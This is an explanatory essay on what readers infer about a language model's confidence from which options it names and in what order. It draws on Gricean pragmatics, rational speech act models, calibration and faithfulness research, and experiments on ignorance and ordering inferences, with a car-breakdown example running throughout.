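# What users infer about an AI's confidence from the options it mentions

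## The question and the ideas it needs

People often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions that have more than one plausible answer. The model may reply with a short list of possibilities without giving their probabilities. The reader then has to judge how likely each one is from little more than which options the model named, how many, and in what order. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long studied how people draw conclusions from such clues when the speaker is human. Computer scientists have recently begun to measure whether a model's wording matches the probabilities it assigns to different answers.

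Suppose the owner of a car that will not start asks a model why, and it replies, "It could be the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump." The owner could then ask the same question in a thousand fresh conversations, insisting each time on a single cause. A lopsided model might name the battery 920 times, the starter motor 50 times and the fuel pump 30 times. A balanced model might name them 360, 340 and 300 times. The original reply fits both models equally well, because each model names all three causes at least some of the time, and their order from most to least frequent matches the order in the reply.

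But the owner would act differently in the two cases if the screen showed the figures. If the model gives a 92% chance that the battery is at fault, it makes sense to find some jump leads and expect to drive away. If it gives 36%, buying a new battery right away would waste money about two times in three, by the model's estimate, so it makes more sense to do a quick test of all three parts first.

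A model that lists several options can also state how likely each one is. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, imagine a model that answers a question about the main city of France. Their preferred reply gives Paris a 75% probability and adds that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. They consider "It is ... or ... or ..." a poorer summary because it mentions all the possibilities but not their relative likelihoods.

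### Model, reader and truth

The car example involves three sets of numbers, and any two of them can disagree.

One set is the model's answer distribution, the probabilities with which it gives each distinct answer when someone asks the same question many times. A language model writes a reply one small piece of text at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a reply gives the probability of that reply, and adding up the probabilities of all replies that mean the same thing gives the probability of an answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as one answer. Likewise, "a dead battery" and "your battery is flat" would count as one answer about the car.

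The reader has another set of probabilities, called the decoded distribution. After reading the option list (the alternatives an answer names, in the order it names them), the car's owner has at least a vague idea of how likely each cause is. An owner who thinks the three causes are about equally likely has decoded 33%, 33% and 33%. One who assumes that the model listed the most likely cause first, and that it is much more likely than the others, might have decoded 80%, 15% and 5%.

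For a single car, the truth is one fault, but over many cars each fault has a frequency. Breakdown figures from the German motoring club ADAC give a rough idea of these frequencies. Its *Pannenstatistik 2025* (2025) names the starter battery as the most common cause of breakdowns, as it has been for years. An earlier year's figures, in Auto-Medienportal's *Starterbatterie macht am häufigsten Ärger*, put the battery at 44.1% of call-outs, the engine and its management system at 22.8%, and the starter motor, alternator, wiring and lighting together at 10.5%. Those shares cover breakdowns of every kind. Without tyres and locks, which seldom stop an engine from starting, the battery's share rises to about 52%. If that is anywhere near right for cars that will not start, a model that has no other information about the car should put roughly half its probability on the battery. The lopsided model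 puts far too much probability on it, and the balanced model puts too little.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their experiments compared the model's confidence in its answer, a person's confidence in that answer after reading the model's explanation, and whether the answer was correct. In their example of a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence in option C is 46%, the confidence of a person who reads its explanation is 95%, and the correct answer is A.

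Steyvers and colleagues also found this gap in their data. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long superseded, and showed participants only the models' explanations, not their probabilities. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the default explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. So the models' probabilities held useful information about which answers to trust, but most of it did not reach the reader. The explanations covered single answers rather than lists of options, but a reader of a list also has only the words to judge from.

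### Faithfulness and calibration

Faithfulness is agreement between what an answer conveys about the model's uncertainty and the model's answer distribution. It compares the reader's numbers with the model's, and the truth does not enter into it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give a formula for it, which *MetaFaith* (2025) also uses. The first step is to split a response into separate assertions A. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two, the second less firmly worded than the first. Each assertion then gets two scores. Its confidence, conf(A), is the share of the model's answers, over repeated sampling, that do not contradict it. Its decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give it on the strength of the wording alone. For a response with N assertions,

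faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

A score of 1 means that the wording and the model's confidence match on every assertion.

The formula carries over to the car if each named cause counts as an assertion and the decoded probabilities serve as decisiveness. Two readers and two models then give four scores:

| What the reader decodes | Lopsided model (92%, 5%, 3%) | Balanced model (36%, 34%, 30%) |
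|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (33%, 33%, 33%) | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| A steep drop in the order named (80%, 15%, 5%) | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The same sentence can convey a model's figures almost perfectly or rather poorly, depending on which model wrote it and who reads it. The two models' figures differ by about 37 percentage points per cause on average, so however a reader interprets the sentence, the average errors for the two models must add up to at least that much. A reader who guesses the midpoints, 64%, 19.5% and 16.5%, is off by nearly 19 points per cause for both models. To do better with both, the reader would need different wording or some outside knowledge of the model.

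The formula treats decisiveness as a reader's judgement, but in practice researchers usually have another language model judge it. That may be good enough for a phrase like "I'm fairly sure", whose meaning people have long debated. Using a model to judge a bare list of causes assumes that we already know what people take the list to mean, which is still in doubt.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence in its answer. For the car, one would collect all the cases in which a model gives a 92% chance that the battery is to blame and check whether it was to blame in about 92% of them. In more than 650 tests on models of the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, Nakkiran and colleagues found that models fresh from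 their initial training on text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the versions further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots generally are, were overconfident.

Good calibration can also be of almost no use to the person with the car. Yona and colleagues point out that a model which gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the balanced model gives 36%, 34% and 30% for every car that fails to start, whatever noises the owner describes, and these are the true frequencies. Its figures are accurate on average, but an owner learns nothing specific to their own car from them.

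A model can be faithful without being calibrated, and vice versa. If the lopsided model writes "I'm 92% sure it's the battery" and the battery is at fault only half the time, the reader correctly learns how confident the model is, but the model is badly informed. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge will fix them. If the battery is at fault 92% of the time and the model offers its bare list of three, the model's probabilities are well calibrated, but an even-handed reader infers 33%. A bare list also states no confidence, so nobody can check its calibration until they have inferred a confidence from it.

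On present evidence, models are not very faithful even when they use explicit hedges. Yona and colleagues report scores of about 0.5 to 0.7 for the best current models, on a version of the measure that weights high and low confidence equally. A model whose wording had no connection with its confidence would score 0.5.

### Grice's maxims

Explanations of why people infer probabilities from a sentence that states none usually start with the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that talk is normally a joint effort, and that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that moment. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations into four categories.

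Quantity calls for as much information as the exchange needs and, Grice added with some hesitation, no more. In his example, someone repairing a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. The owner of the dead car likewise expects the model to share the information it has that would help them decide what to check.

Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. An owner who trusts the model to follow this maxim will assume that there is a reason the fuel pump is on the list.

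Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Grice admitted that its brevity hid a number of problems. Here it means that the causes should apply to this car and this failure. For example, an answer about an electric car should not list a faulty fuel pump.

Under the maxim of manner, speakers should be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly. The expectation of brevity justifies a model in listing only three causes when a workshop manual might list thirty. The expectation of order gives the reader some reason to think the model put the battery first deliberately.

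The maxims can conflict. In one of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France," which is less information than he needs. Since he has no reason to think the speaker is being unhelpful, he concludes that the speaker does not know the town and would have had to guess. Grice called this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it, and the hearer works it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

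A speaker can cancel an implicature, taking it back without contradiction, but can't do this with the literal content of a sentence. In Grice's example, a driver standing by a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The implicature is that the garage is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell. If the passer-by adds, "but it closed down last year", the implicature is cancelled and the original statement is still true. A model could do the same by adding "in no particular order" to its list of causes. Grice also noted that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. Every word of the lopsided model's list is true, but an owner who concludes from it that the three causes are equally likely is badly wrong about what the model would answer.

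The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes a problem with Grice's account that bears directly on lists. A speaker could usually be cooperating in several ways, so the assumption of cooperation does not single out one implicature. This is called the problem of determinacy. A model that names three causes could be listing three equally likely ones, one likely cause and two unlikely ones, or every cause above some probability cut-off, and each would be cooperative. Grice accepted much of this and allowed that an implicature may be an open-ended set of possible explanations. The maxims can therefore explain why a list suggests probabilities to the car's owner, but they don't settle what those probabilities are, and only experiments can show which reading people choose.

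The other objection concerns intentions. On Grice's view, what a speaker implicates depends on what the speaker means to convey, and the speaker has to think that the hearer can work it out. It is far from clear that a language model meets that condition when it writes "the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump". But the owner can draw the inference whether or not it does. People can presume cooperation where there is none, as they do with an evasive witness, and the conclusion they reach still affects what they do next.

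We still need evidence on whether readers infer probabilities from option lists, and whether the lists that models write support those inferences. There is already some reason to doubt the second. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that a model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, yet its replies typically contain no hedge, or one that doesn't reflect the variation. A list improves on this by showing that there is more than one candidate answer, but its choice and order of options may not match the distribution of the model's answers. A mismatch does little harm if readers infer nothing from those features, but if they infer a lot, a model can mislead them with sentences that are entirely true.

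## What naming or leaving out an option conveys

A mechanic who says "It's the battery or the starter motor" normally conveys that they don't know which. Linguists call this an ignorance inference, and it goes beyond the literal meaning. In logic, "A or B" is true whenever at least one of the two is true, so a mechanic who knew it was the battery could say the same sentence and it would still be true.

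### From "or" to "doesn't know which"

*Spreading ignorance* (Marty, Degano and Romoli, 2026) sets out the usual derivation, which rests on Grice's maxims of quality and quantity. Applied to the mechanic, it has four steps.

1. The mechanic believes what they said, that the fault is in the battery or the starter motor.
2. The mechanic could have said "It's the battery" instead, which would have been relevant to the owner's question and more informative.
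3. A cooperative speaker who believed the more informative statement would have made it. So the mechanic does not believe that it's the battery and, by the same reasoning, does not believe that it's the starter motor.
4. The mechanic has not ruled out the battery either. If they had, they would have to believe that it's the starter motor, and step 3 excludes that. The same goes for ruling out the starter motor.

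A list of three needs one more comparison. Step 3 shows that the mechanic has not settled on any single part, but they might still have ruled out the fuel pump and be undecided between the other two. To exclude this, the owner has to consider the shorter list, "the battery or the starter motor". That list is more informative, so a mechanic who believed it would have said that instead. The owner can therefore infer that the mechanic has not ruled out the fuel pump.

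How likely the fuel pump must be before a speaker should mention it depends on how sure people must be before they assert something. Marty and colleagues leave this open, since some philosophers require knowledge and others only belief or something weaker. If speakers may assert only what is certain, they should list the fuel pump even at 0.1%. If 90% is enough, a speaker who gives the battery 92% should just say that it's the battery. When a speaker with this 90% threshold names three options and the fault must be one of them, the owner can infer that each has a probability above 10%, because otherwise the speaker could have dropped it and still had a list with at least 90%.

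Taken literally, the reply in the car example, "It could be the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump", is true if even one of them could be at fault, but people take it to mean that each of them could be. Marty, Romoli and colleagues give a similar example in *What makes an inference robust?*: telling someone that a box might hold a blue ball or a yellow one conveys that blue is possible and so is yellow. They found that such inferences are robust for sentences with "or" but much weaker for sentences built from "not" and "and". So "The battery and the starter motor can't both be fine" should suggest less about each part than "The battery or the starter motor is faulty", although the two are logically equivalent.

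### Options left out

The owner may also notice that the reply doesn't mention the alternator, and conclude that the alternator is fine or not worth considering. This is an exhaustivity inference. It lowers the residual, which is the probability that none of the named options is correct. An owner who draws the inference in full sets the residual to zero.

Quantity alone does not let the owner conclude that the speaker has ruled out the alternator. It shows only that the speaker was not in a position to say "It could also be the alternator", either because they believe it couldn't be or because they don't know. *Scalar and Ignorance Inferences Are Both Computed Immediately* (Zhan, 2018) explains that the listener has to judge whether the speaker is likely to have an opinion on the matter. If so, the listener concludes that the unspoken statement is false; otherwise, they conclude only that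 the speaker doesn't know. Linguists call the belief that the speaker is informed the competence assumption.

A speaker who leaves out an option hasn't necessarily ruled it out. A mechanic listing what a fault "could be" might omit the alternator because they never thought of it, or because they put it at 2% and wanted to be brief. Assuming they ruled it out seems reasonable because "could be" reports the speaker's own view, and people usually know what they have ruled out.

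The competence assumption is hard to reconcile with the ignorance inference, because a listener who applies both to one sentence must think the speaker well informed about some things and ignorant about closely related ones. The same problem arises when people infer "not both" from "A or B", as they often do. Tsvilodub, van Tiel and Franke illustrate it with the sentence "Peter ate a doughnut or a beignet" in *The role of relevance, competence, and priors for scalar inferences*. The speaker would have to know that Peter didn't eat both without knowing which one he ate, perhaps from seeing him at a distance eat a single item. A mechanic might be in this position after hearing a click that points to the electrical system but not to a particular part of it.

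People seem to combine the inferences without effort. Zhan tracked the eye movements of 37 Mandarin-speaking students who heard, for example, that a box contained a cow or a rooster, and then picked the box being described from four on a screen. Some boxes were open and others closed, and some held one animal and others two. The students' gaze showed that they inferred "not both" and "the speaker doesn't know which" almost simultaneously, as soon as they heard "or". So people probably don't go through the four steps in sequence, though the steps explain why the inference is reasonable.

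In *Attentional Pragmatics* (2022), the linguist Matthijs Westera argues that exhaustivity arises from what speakers did not mention, or did not mean to draw attention to, rather than from what they did not assert. This account suits option lists well, because a speaker who lists the fuel pump draws attention to it without asserting that it is broken, while a speaker who omits the alternator doesn't draw attention to it.

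### The mystery box

In the derivation above, the conclusion that each option might be true (step 4) depends on the conclusion that the speaker isn't sure of either (step 3). In *The ups and downs of ignorance*, Degano, Marty and colleagues (2025) call the step 4 conclusion "possibility" and the step 3 conclusion "uncertainty". They tested whether people ever infer possibility without uncertainty.

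Participants saw a row of four boxes, three open and one closed, and a character who could see into the open ones. They learned that the closed "mystery box" always had the same contents as one of the open boxes, and that the character knew this. The character then said, "The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball," and participants clicked "Good" or "Bad" to judge whether the statement was right, given what the character knew.

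In the two most important arrangements, every open box contained a yellow ball, so the character could be certain that the mystery box did too, and it would be false to infer that the character was uncertain. One arrangement also had a blue ball in at least one open box, which made blue possible, while the other had no blue balls. If people can infer possibility only from uncertainty, they should judge the sentence the same way in both.

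They did not, in any of three experiments. The table gives the share of "Good" answers.

| What the character could see | Experiment 1 (86 people) | Experiment 2 (87 people) | Experiment 3 (82 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow certain, blue possible | 94.7% | 95.2% | 88.2% |
| Yellow certain, blue impossible | 35.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| Sentence not certain to be true | 3.8% | 16.2% | 12.8% |

Almost everyone accepted "yellow or blue" from a character who was certain of yellow, as long as blue was possible. When blue wasn't possible, more than half of the answers were "Bad".

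The second and third experiments tested rival explanations. In Experiment 1, the boxes without blue balls contained balls of other colours, such as green, and people might have objected to the character's silence about green. Some evidently did, since 42% of answers were "Bad" even when yellow and blue were both possible and neither was certain, but one box also held a green ball. This objection reflects an exhaustivity inference, which people often draw, but far from always. Experiment 2 removed the other colours, and the gap remained. Experiment 3 reversed the order of the two colours in the sentence, in case people were reading it as "only a yellow ball, or a blue ball", and the gap still remained.

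One explanation, which Degano and colleagues take from the logician Maria Aloni, is that people dislike "empty" ways of making a sentence true. Before accepting "A or B", they look for at least one possible case of A and one of B, and they don't consider what else the speaker might have said. The other explanation is that participants already knew what the character knew, so they didn't need to infer it. Degano and colleagues reply that participants should then have stopped inferring possibility as well as uncertainty. But they suspect that judging a sentence is more like deciding whether to say it than like interpreting it, and that people might still infer uncertainty when someone says the sentence to them. The car's owner is in that position, so the experiments don't show that owners would fail to infer uncertainty.

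The dispute also matters less for the car than for the boxes. A box can contain both colours, but the car in the example has only one fault. If three mutually exclusive causes are each possible, none of them can be certain, so uncertainty follows from possibility without a Gricean inference. Either way, the owner learns only that each cause has a probability above 0% and below 100%, which is true in both the lopsided model (92%, 5%, 3%) and the balanced one (36%, 34%, 30%).

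Participants also differed from one another. When yellow was certain and blue was impossible, their acceptance rates formed two peaks instead of clustering around the average. If readers of option lists divide in a similar way, an average decoded distribution could describe very few of them.

### Options with more than one part

Sometimes an option contains two claims, as in "It's the fuel pump, or the battery is flat and the alternator has failed". Marty, Degano and Romoli noticed that listeners tend to take a speaker who is unsure about such an option to be unsure about each of its parts. Their example is "Ed has five children, or Tom has three and Sam has two." When the question is how many children each man has, a listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know whether Tom has three and doesn't know whether Sam has two. Neither conclusion follows from the speaker being unsure about the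 pair, because the speaker could be sure about one man and unsure only about the other.

The evidence is that a sentence with "or" sounds wrong when one part is something the speaker must know. "Ed has five children, or I have two and Tom has three" is odd because people know how many children they have. These are linguists' judgements of example sentences, not experimental results, but this one is easy to agree with.

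The standard account can explain this because the speaker could have added "Tom has three children", which was relevant, and should have done so if they believed it. Marty and colleagues contrast this account with inquisitive semantics, a theory in which the only alternatives are the options in the sentence itself. That theory treats "Tom has three and Sam has two" as a single option, so it predicts that the speaker is unsure about the whole option but doesn't predict that they are unsure about each part. On the standard account, the car's owner can infer that the speaker isn't even sure that the battery is flat.

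Listeners don't always take a speaker to be unsure about everything mentioned in an "or" sentence. Suppose everyone knows that Ed worked on Saturday, and on Sunday they see him going into his office. If someone says that either he forgot something or he is working both days this weekend, listeners don't conclude that the speaker doubts he worked on Saturday. Marty and colleagues suggest this is because Saturday on its own is irrelevant to why Ed came in on Sunday, but they don't yet have a full account of when uncertainty about an option extends to its parts. They also consider the mystery-box results an unsolved problem for the standard view, along with the weakness of inferences about a speaker's ignorance in sentences with "not both".

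### Competence, relevance and prior probability

If these inferences depend on reasoning about the speaker, they should change with the listener's beliefs about the speaker and the situation. Tsvilodub, van Tiel and Franke tested three such beliefs with 206 participants and 64 short stories. For each story, participants rated how likely it was that the speaker knew the relevant facts, how much those facts mattered to the listener, and how probable the stronger statement (with "all" or "and") was beforehand. They then rated how safely one could infer "not all" from "some", or "not both" from "or".

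The more participants thought the speaker knew, the more readily they inferred "not both" from "or". The speaker's competence also affected whether they inferred "not all" from "some", and they were less willing to do so when "all" had been likely from the start. Prior probability had no clear effect on the "or" inference in the main analysis, but one appeared when Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the ratings for each story. Relevance had no clear effect on either inference.

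The result for relevance is surprising, and it may reflect how the stories handled relevance. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked how important the information was to the hearer. Arjen Zondervan's earlier experiments varied relevance in other ways, such as by changing the question the speaker was answering. People in those experiments inferred "not both" 73% of the time when it was relevant and 55% when it wasn't. The question also seems to affect whether people infer that the speaker doesn't know which option is true. If the owner asks, "Is it something you can fix today?" and the mechanic replies, "Yes, it's the battery or the starter motor," the mechanic may well know which one and not think it worth saying.

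The inference also depends on the speaker trying to be helpful. "Ed has five children or I do, guess which!" does not suggest that the speaker doesn't know which is true, because we expect people who set a puzzle to withhold information. The inference from "or" to "not both" may persist even when we don't expect the speaker to be fully informative. Zumchak and Schwarz, in *Gricean views of exhaustification*, discuss an example of this, a game show described by the linguist Danny Fox. Westera's attention-based theory was meant to explain such cases, but Zumchak and Schwarz find a gap in the explanation and argue that either of two repairs would depart from Grice's original view.

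What listeners infer from an unmentioned option also depends on how much they expected to hear it. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, studied pairs of a weaker and a stronger word. In one dataset they used, everyone who read "sometimes" inferred "not always", but only 4% inferred "not hideous" from "ugly". They used language models to estimate how much people would expect the stronger word. The more expected it was, the more often people took its absence to mean that it didn't apply. Across different word pairs, this held reliably only when they counted words of similar meaning together, which suggests that people have an idea in mind rather than an exact word.

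The principle should also apply to lists of causes, though Hu and colleagues did not study them. If a reply doesn't mention the alternator, a driver who has replaced two of them will notice and may conclude that this car's symptoms don't fit an alternator fault, but a driver who has never heard of an alternator can't infer anything from the omission.

### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically. In the model, a listener considers how likely a speaker would have been to choose these words in each possible situation, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) gives the basic version, which has three layers. Here s is a state of the world, u is an utterance and P(s) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks.

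- Literal listener: L₀(s | u) is proportional to P(s) if u is true in s, and is 0 otherwise.
- Speaker: S(u | s) is proportional to exp(α × [ln L₀(s | u) − cost(u)]).
- Listener: L(s | u) = P(s) × S(u | s) / Σ P(s′) × S(u | s′), where the sum runs over all the states s′.

The literal listener discards every state in which the utterance is false. The speaker prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to the right state, and avoids long or awkward ones. The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. The listener in the last line represents a real person, and infers the state from the speaker's choice of utterance.

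For example, suppose three letters have arrived, and it is equally likely that none, one, two or three of them contain a cheque. The speaker can say that none, some or all of them do. "Some" is literally true of one, two or three cheques, so a listener who takes it literally gives each of those states a probability of 1/3. The same listener, hearing "all", gives three cheques a probability of 1. With α at 1 and no penalty on any word, a speaker who knows that there are three cheques says "all" three-quarters of the time and "some" one-quarter of the time. With one or two cheques, the speaker can only say "some". A listener who takes the speaker's choices into account therefore weights the three states 1, 1 and ¼ on hearing "some", which makes the probability of three cheques 11%. With a more reliable speaker, at an α of 3.4, it falls to about 1%. How strongly the listener infers "not all"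 thus depends on α, and the inference needs no rule that "some" excludes "all".

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the model to speakers who have seen only part of the situation. This speaker averages over the states that might be true given what they have seen. If Laura has opened two of the three letters and found a cheque in each, she can't say "all", because she doesn't know about the third. Her best option is then "some", which is hardly evidence against three cheques.

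In one experiment, 50 people read that Laura had looked at one, two or all three letters and had reported that some of the three contained cheques. They then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet much less on three cheques than on two, inferring "not all" from "some". When she had looked at only one or two, they did not bet significantly more on two than on three, so that inference had disappeared.

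A second experiment used numbers. When Laura had opened two letters and said that one contained a cheque, people bet about as much on there being two cheques in total as on one, but less on three. This makes sense because one opened letter was empty, which ruled out three cheques, but the unopened letter could contain a second. Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets.

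That figure leaves out quite a few trials in which participants had unexpected views of what Laura knew. When she had looked at only two of the three letters, participants still bet an average of $35 of their $100 that she knew the exact number. An extended model that used all participants' stated beliefs about her knowledge fitted about as well, with a correlation of 0.95. Listeners' inferences depend on how much they think the speaker knows, which they can overestimate.

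Cremers and colleagues found that the basic model makes a wrong prediction when two things usually go together. It predicts that a speaker may mention just one and rely on the listener to infer the other, so leaving something out could make it seem more likely. They tested this with a story about Alex, who is buying lunch and can have a sandwich alone or a sandwich and soup at a discount. Changing the discount changed how likely participants thought she was to order soup, and their average estimate was 70%. Some participants then said how Alex would answer if someone asked what she had ordered. Others learned that she had answered "The sandwich" and estimated the chance that she had also ordered soup.

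All 72 people who had to report both items mentioned the soup. A listener who knew this would conclude from "The sandwich" that there was no soup, however likely soup had seemed before. Participants generally lowered their estimates of the chance of soup, but these stayed well above zero and were higher among people who had initially thought soup more likely. Only 15 of 147 raised their estimates, in a pattern that looks like random error. In the best-fitting versions of the model, the meaning of the sentence itself excluded soup.

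So listeners gave the omission less weight than the speakers' behaviour warranted. An owner who thinks alternators often fail may likewise still think there's a fair chance the alternator is at fault after reading a list without it, even if the speaker would certainly have named it.

### Naming rules

The car's owner needs to infer the speaker's probabilities rather than a number of cheques. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes versions of the model in which the listener reasons about the speaker's beliefs. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) applies a similar idea to sentences with "if", and counts a speaker as uncertain about an event when the speaker gives it a probability that is neither too low nor too high. An option list can be modeled the same way. Each state is now a belief state, a set of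 probabilities for the three causes, and the speaker's layer becomes a naming rule that determines which options the speaker mentions in each state.

Suppose the owner thinks the speaker is equally likely to be in any of three belief states. The probabilities for the battery, starter motor and fuel pump are 92%, 5% and 3% in the first state; 60%, 30% and 10% in the second; and 36%, 34% and 30% in the third. The causes rank in the same order in every state, so the owner can't infer the state from the order in which the speaker names them. The table shows how many options the speaker names under each of three rules, and the probability that an owner who knows the rule should assign to the battery after hearing all three options.

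| Naming rule | 92%, 5%, 3% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 36%, 34%, 30% | Battery, after a list of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name every option above 15% | One option | Two options | Three options | 36% |
| Name every option above 4% | Two options | Three options | Three options | 48% |
| Always name three options | Three options | Three options | Three options | 62.7% |

Under the 15% rule, the length of the list identifies the belief state, so the owner can work out all three probabilities even though the speaker states none. A speaker who asserts only what they are at least 85% confident in, and who names as few causes as that allows, would produce the same lists. Under the 4% rule, a list of three is consistent with two of the states. If the speaker always names three causes, the owner learns nothing from the list, and the best estimate is the average of the three states, which is 62.7% for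 the battery, 23% for the starter motor and 14.3% for the fuel pump.

If the AI named every possible option, it would also name three every time, because no option in the example has a probability of zero. People in the mystery-box experiments most reliably inferred that each named option was possible, but that inference doesn't help the owner tell the three states apart. To do that, the owner has to believe that the AI names only options above some higher probability cut-off, and the reply doesn't include one.

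An owner who assumes the wrong rule can badly misjudge the speaker's confidence. If the owner assumes the 15% rule but the speaker always names three options, the owner will put the battery at 36% when the speaker may put it at 92%. The opposite mistake leads to a smaller error, with the owner putting the battery at 62.7% when the speaker puts it at 36%. An owner who gives the two rules equal odds should put the battery at about 56% and the other two options at about 26% and 18%.

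These results also depend on what else the speaker might have said. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) notes that researchers often choose the alternatives in such models by hand, and instead uses language models to generate them. In the car example, the owner might expect a speaker who always names three options to add "most likely the battery" whenever its probability is above 50%. A list of three without that phrase then points to the third state again, and the battery's probability drops from 62.7% to 36%, because the owner draws an inference from the missing phrase as they would from a missing option under the 15% rule.

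An owner can learn which rule the speaker is likely to be following from its other answers, if owners reason about machines this way at all. Suppose the owner starts with equal odds on the 15% rule and the always-three rule, and asks about several unrelated problems, each with the same three belief states equally likely. Under the 15% rule, only one answer in three would contain three options. The chance that the speaker is following the 15% rule therefore falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 after one list of three, 1 in 10 after two, and 1 in 28 after three. A list of two would rule out the always-three rule.

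## What the order of options conveys

In the naming-rule example, the owner already knew how the causes ranked. An owner who doesn't know might infer the ranking from the order of the list. If speakers name the most likely cause first, a speaker who starts with the battery thinks it is a more likely cause than the starter motor.

Under Grice's maxim of manner, speakers should be orderly, but *Cooperation in Online Conversations* points out that the right order is not always clear. People usually expect events to be described in the order they happened, so "They took a shower and went out" means something different from "They went out and took a shower." The possible causes of a breakdown have no such sequence, so the reader has to interpret their order some other way, and likelihood is an obvious candidate.

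### Why speakers might start with the likeliest option

Speakers often don't plan the order of options. In *Accessibility and Historical Change*, Goldberg and Lee (2021) argue that people tend to name first whatever comes to mind most easily. Before the 1930s, English speakers generally put the man first in pairs such as "uncle and aunt", but they said "mother and dad". Goldberg and Lee argue that people retrieved "mother" faster because it was about 100 times as common as "dad". Perceived importance also affects the order. In an experiment they describe, people writing about fictional gay couples tended to name the higher-earning or physically larger partner first.

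The first option that comes to mind is often a good guess. A mechanic who has replaced hundreds of batteries and a few fuel pumps will probably think of the battery first. *Option generation in decision making* describes a study by Johnson and Raab in which handball players came up with possible moves under time pressure, and the moves they thought of earlier tended to be better. Choosing a good move differs from finding a likely cause, but if diagnosis works similarly, even an unplanned list will run roughly from likely to unlikely.

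Sometimes the first thing to come to mind is just the easiest to notice. Clarke, Elsner and Rohde (2015), in *Giving Good Directions*, analysed 1,672 descriptions written to help someone else find a particular figure in the crowded scenes of the *Where's Wally?* books. The writers often named a landmark before the figure, and the larger the landmark, the more likely they were to do so. They may have done this because they saw the landmark first or because they thought it would help the other person, and a second study found that this order did help people search faster.

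### Ranked lists

Search engines show people lists every day with the best answer at the top. In *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they used Google results, some of which the researchers had secretly rearranged. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007), 22 students were each given ten questions. They strongly favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant than others on the page.

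In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. One group saw Google's ten results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. The result Google ranked first received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the page. Nobody in the first group chose any of Google's last five results, but when these moved to the top half of the page, each received up to 10% of the clicks.

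Position clearly mattered, but half the students still found the best result when it was in last place. The students' ratings of how relevant each result looked predicted their clicks much better than position did, though position had more influence on where they looked. Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that their participants, mostly students of library and information science, may have been unusually good at searching.

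People may click the top result because they trust the ranking, or because they take the first acceptable link without reading the rest. Guan and Cutrell (2007) found in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* that people took longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low on the list, which fits either explanation. These experiments show that order affects choice, but trust in the search engine's judgement is only one possible cause.

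Search results are also only loosely comparable to lists of options. Users can read the names of three car parts in a second or two, so they have less reason to stop at the first. But they can judge a search result by its description, while the car owner may know nothing about starter motors and have only the order to go by. People also know that search engines rank their results, but options joined by "or" aren't explicitly ranked.

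### Inferring what the speaker believes

The best evidence that people infer frequency from order comes from a 1972 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a survey of all the families with six children in a city, in which 72 families had births in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl. People then estimated how many families had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two sequences are equally likely, but 75 of 92 people gave a number below 72. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people think a sequence is less likely when it looks less typical of the population, in which about half of children are girls.

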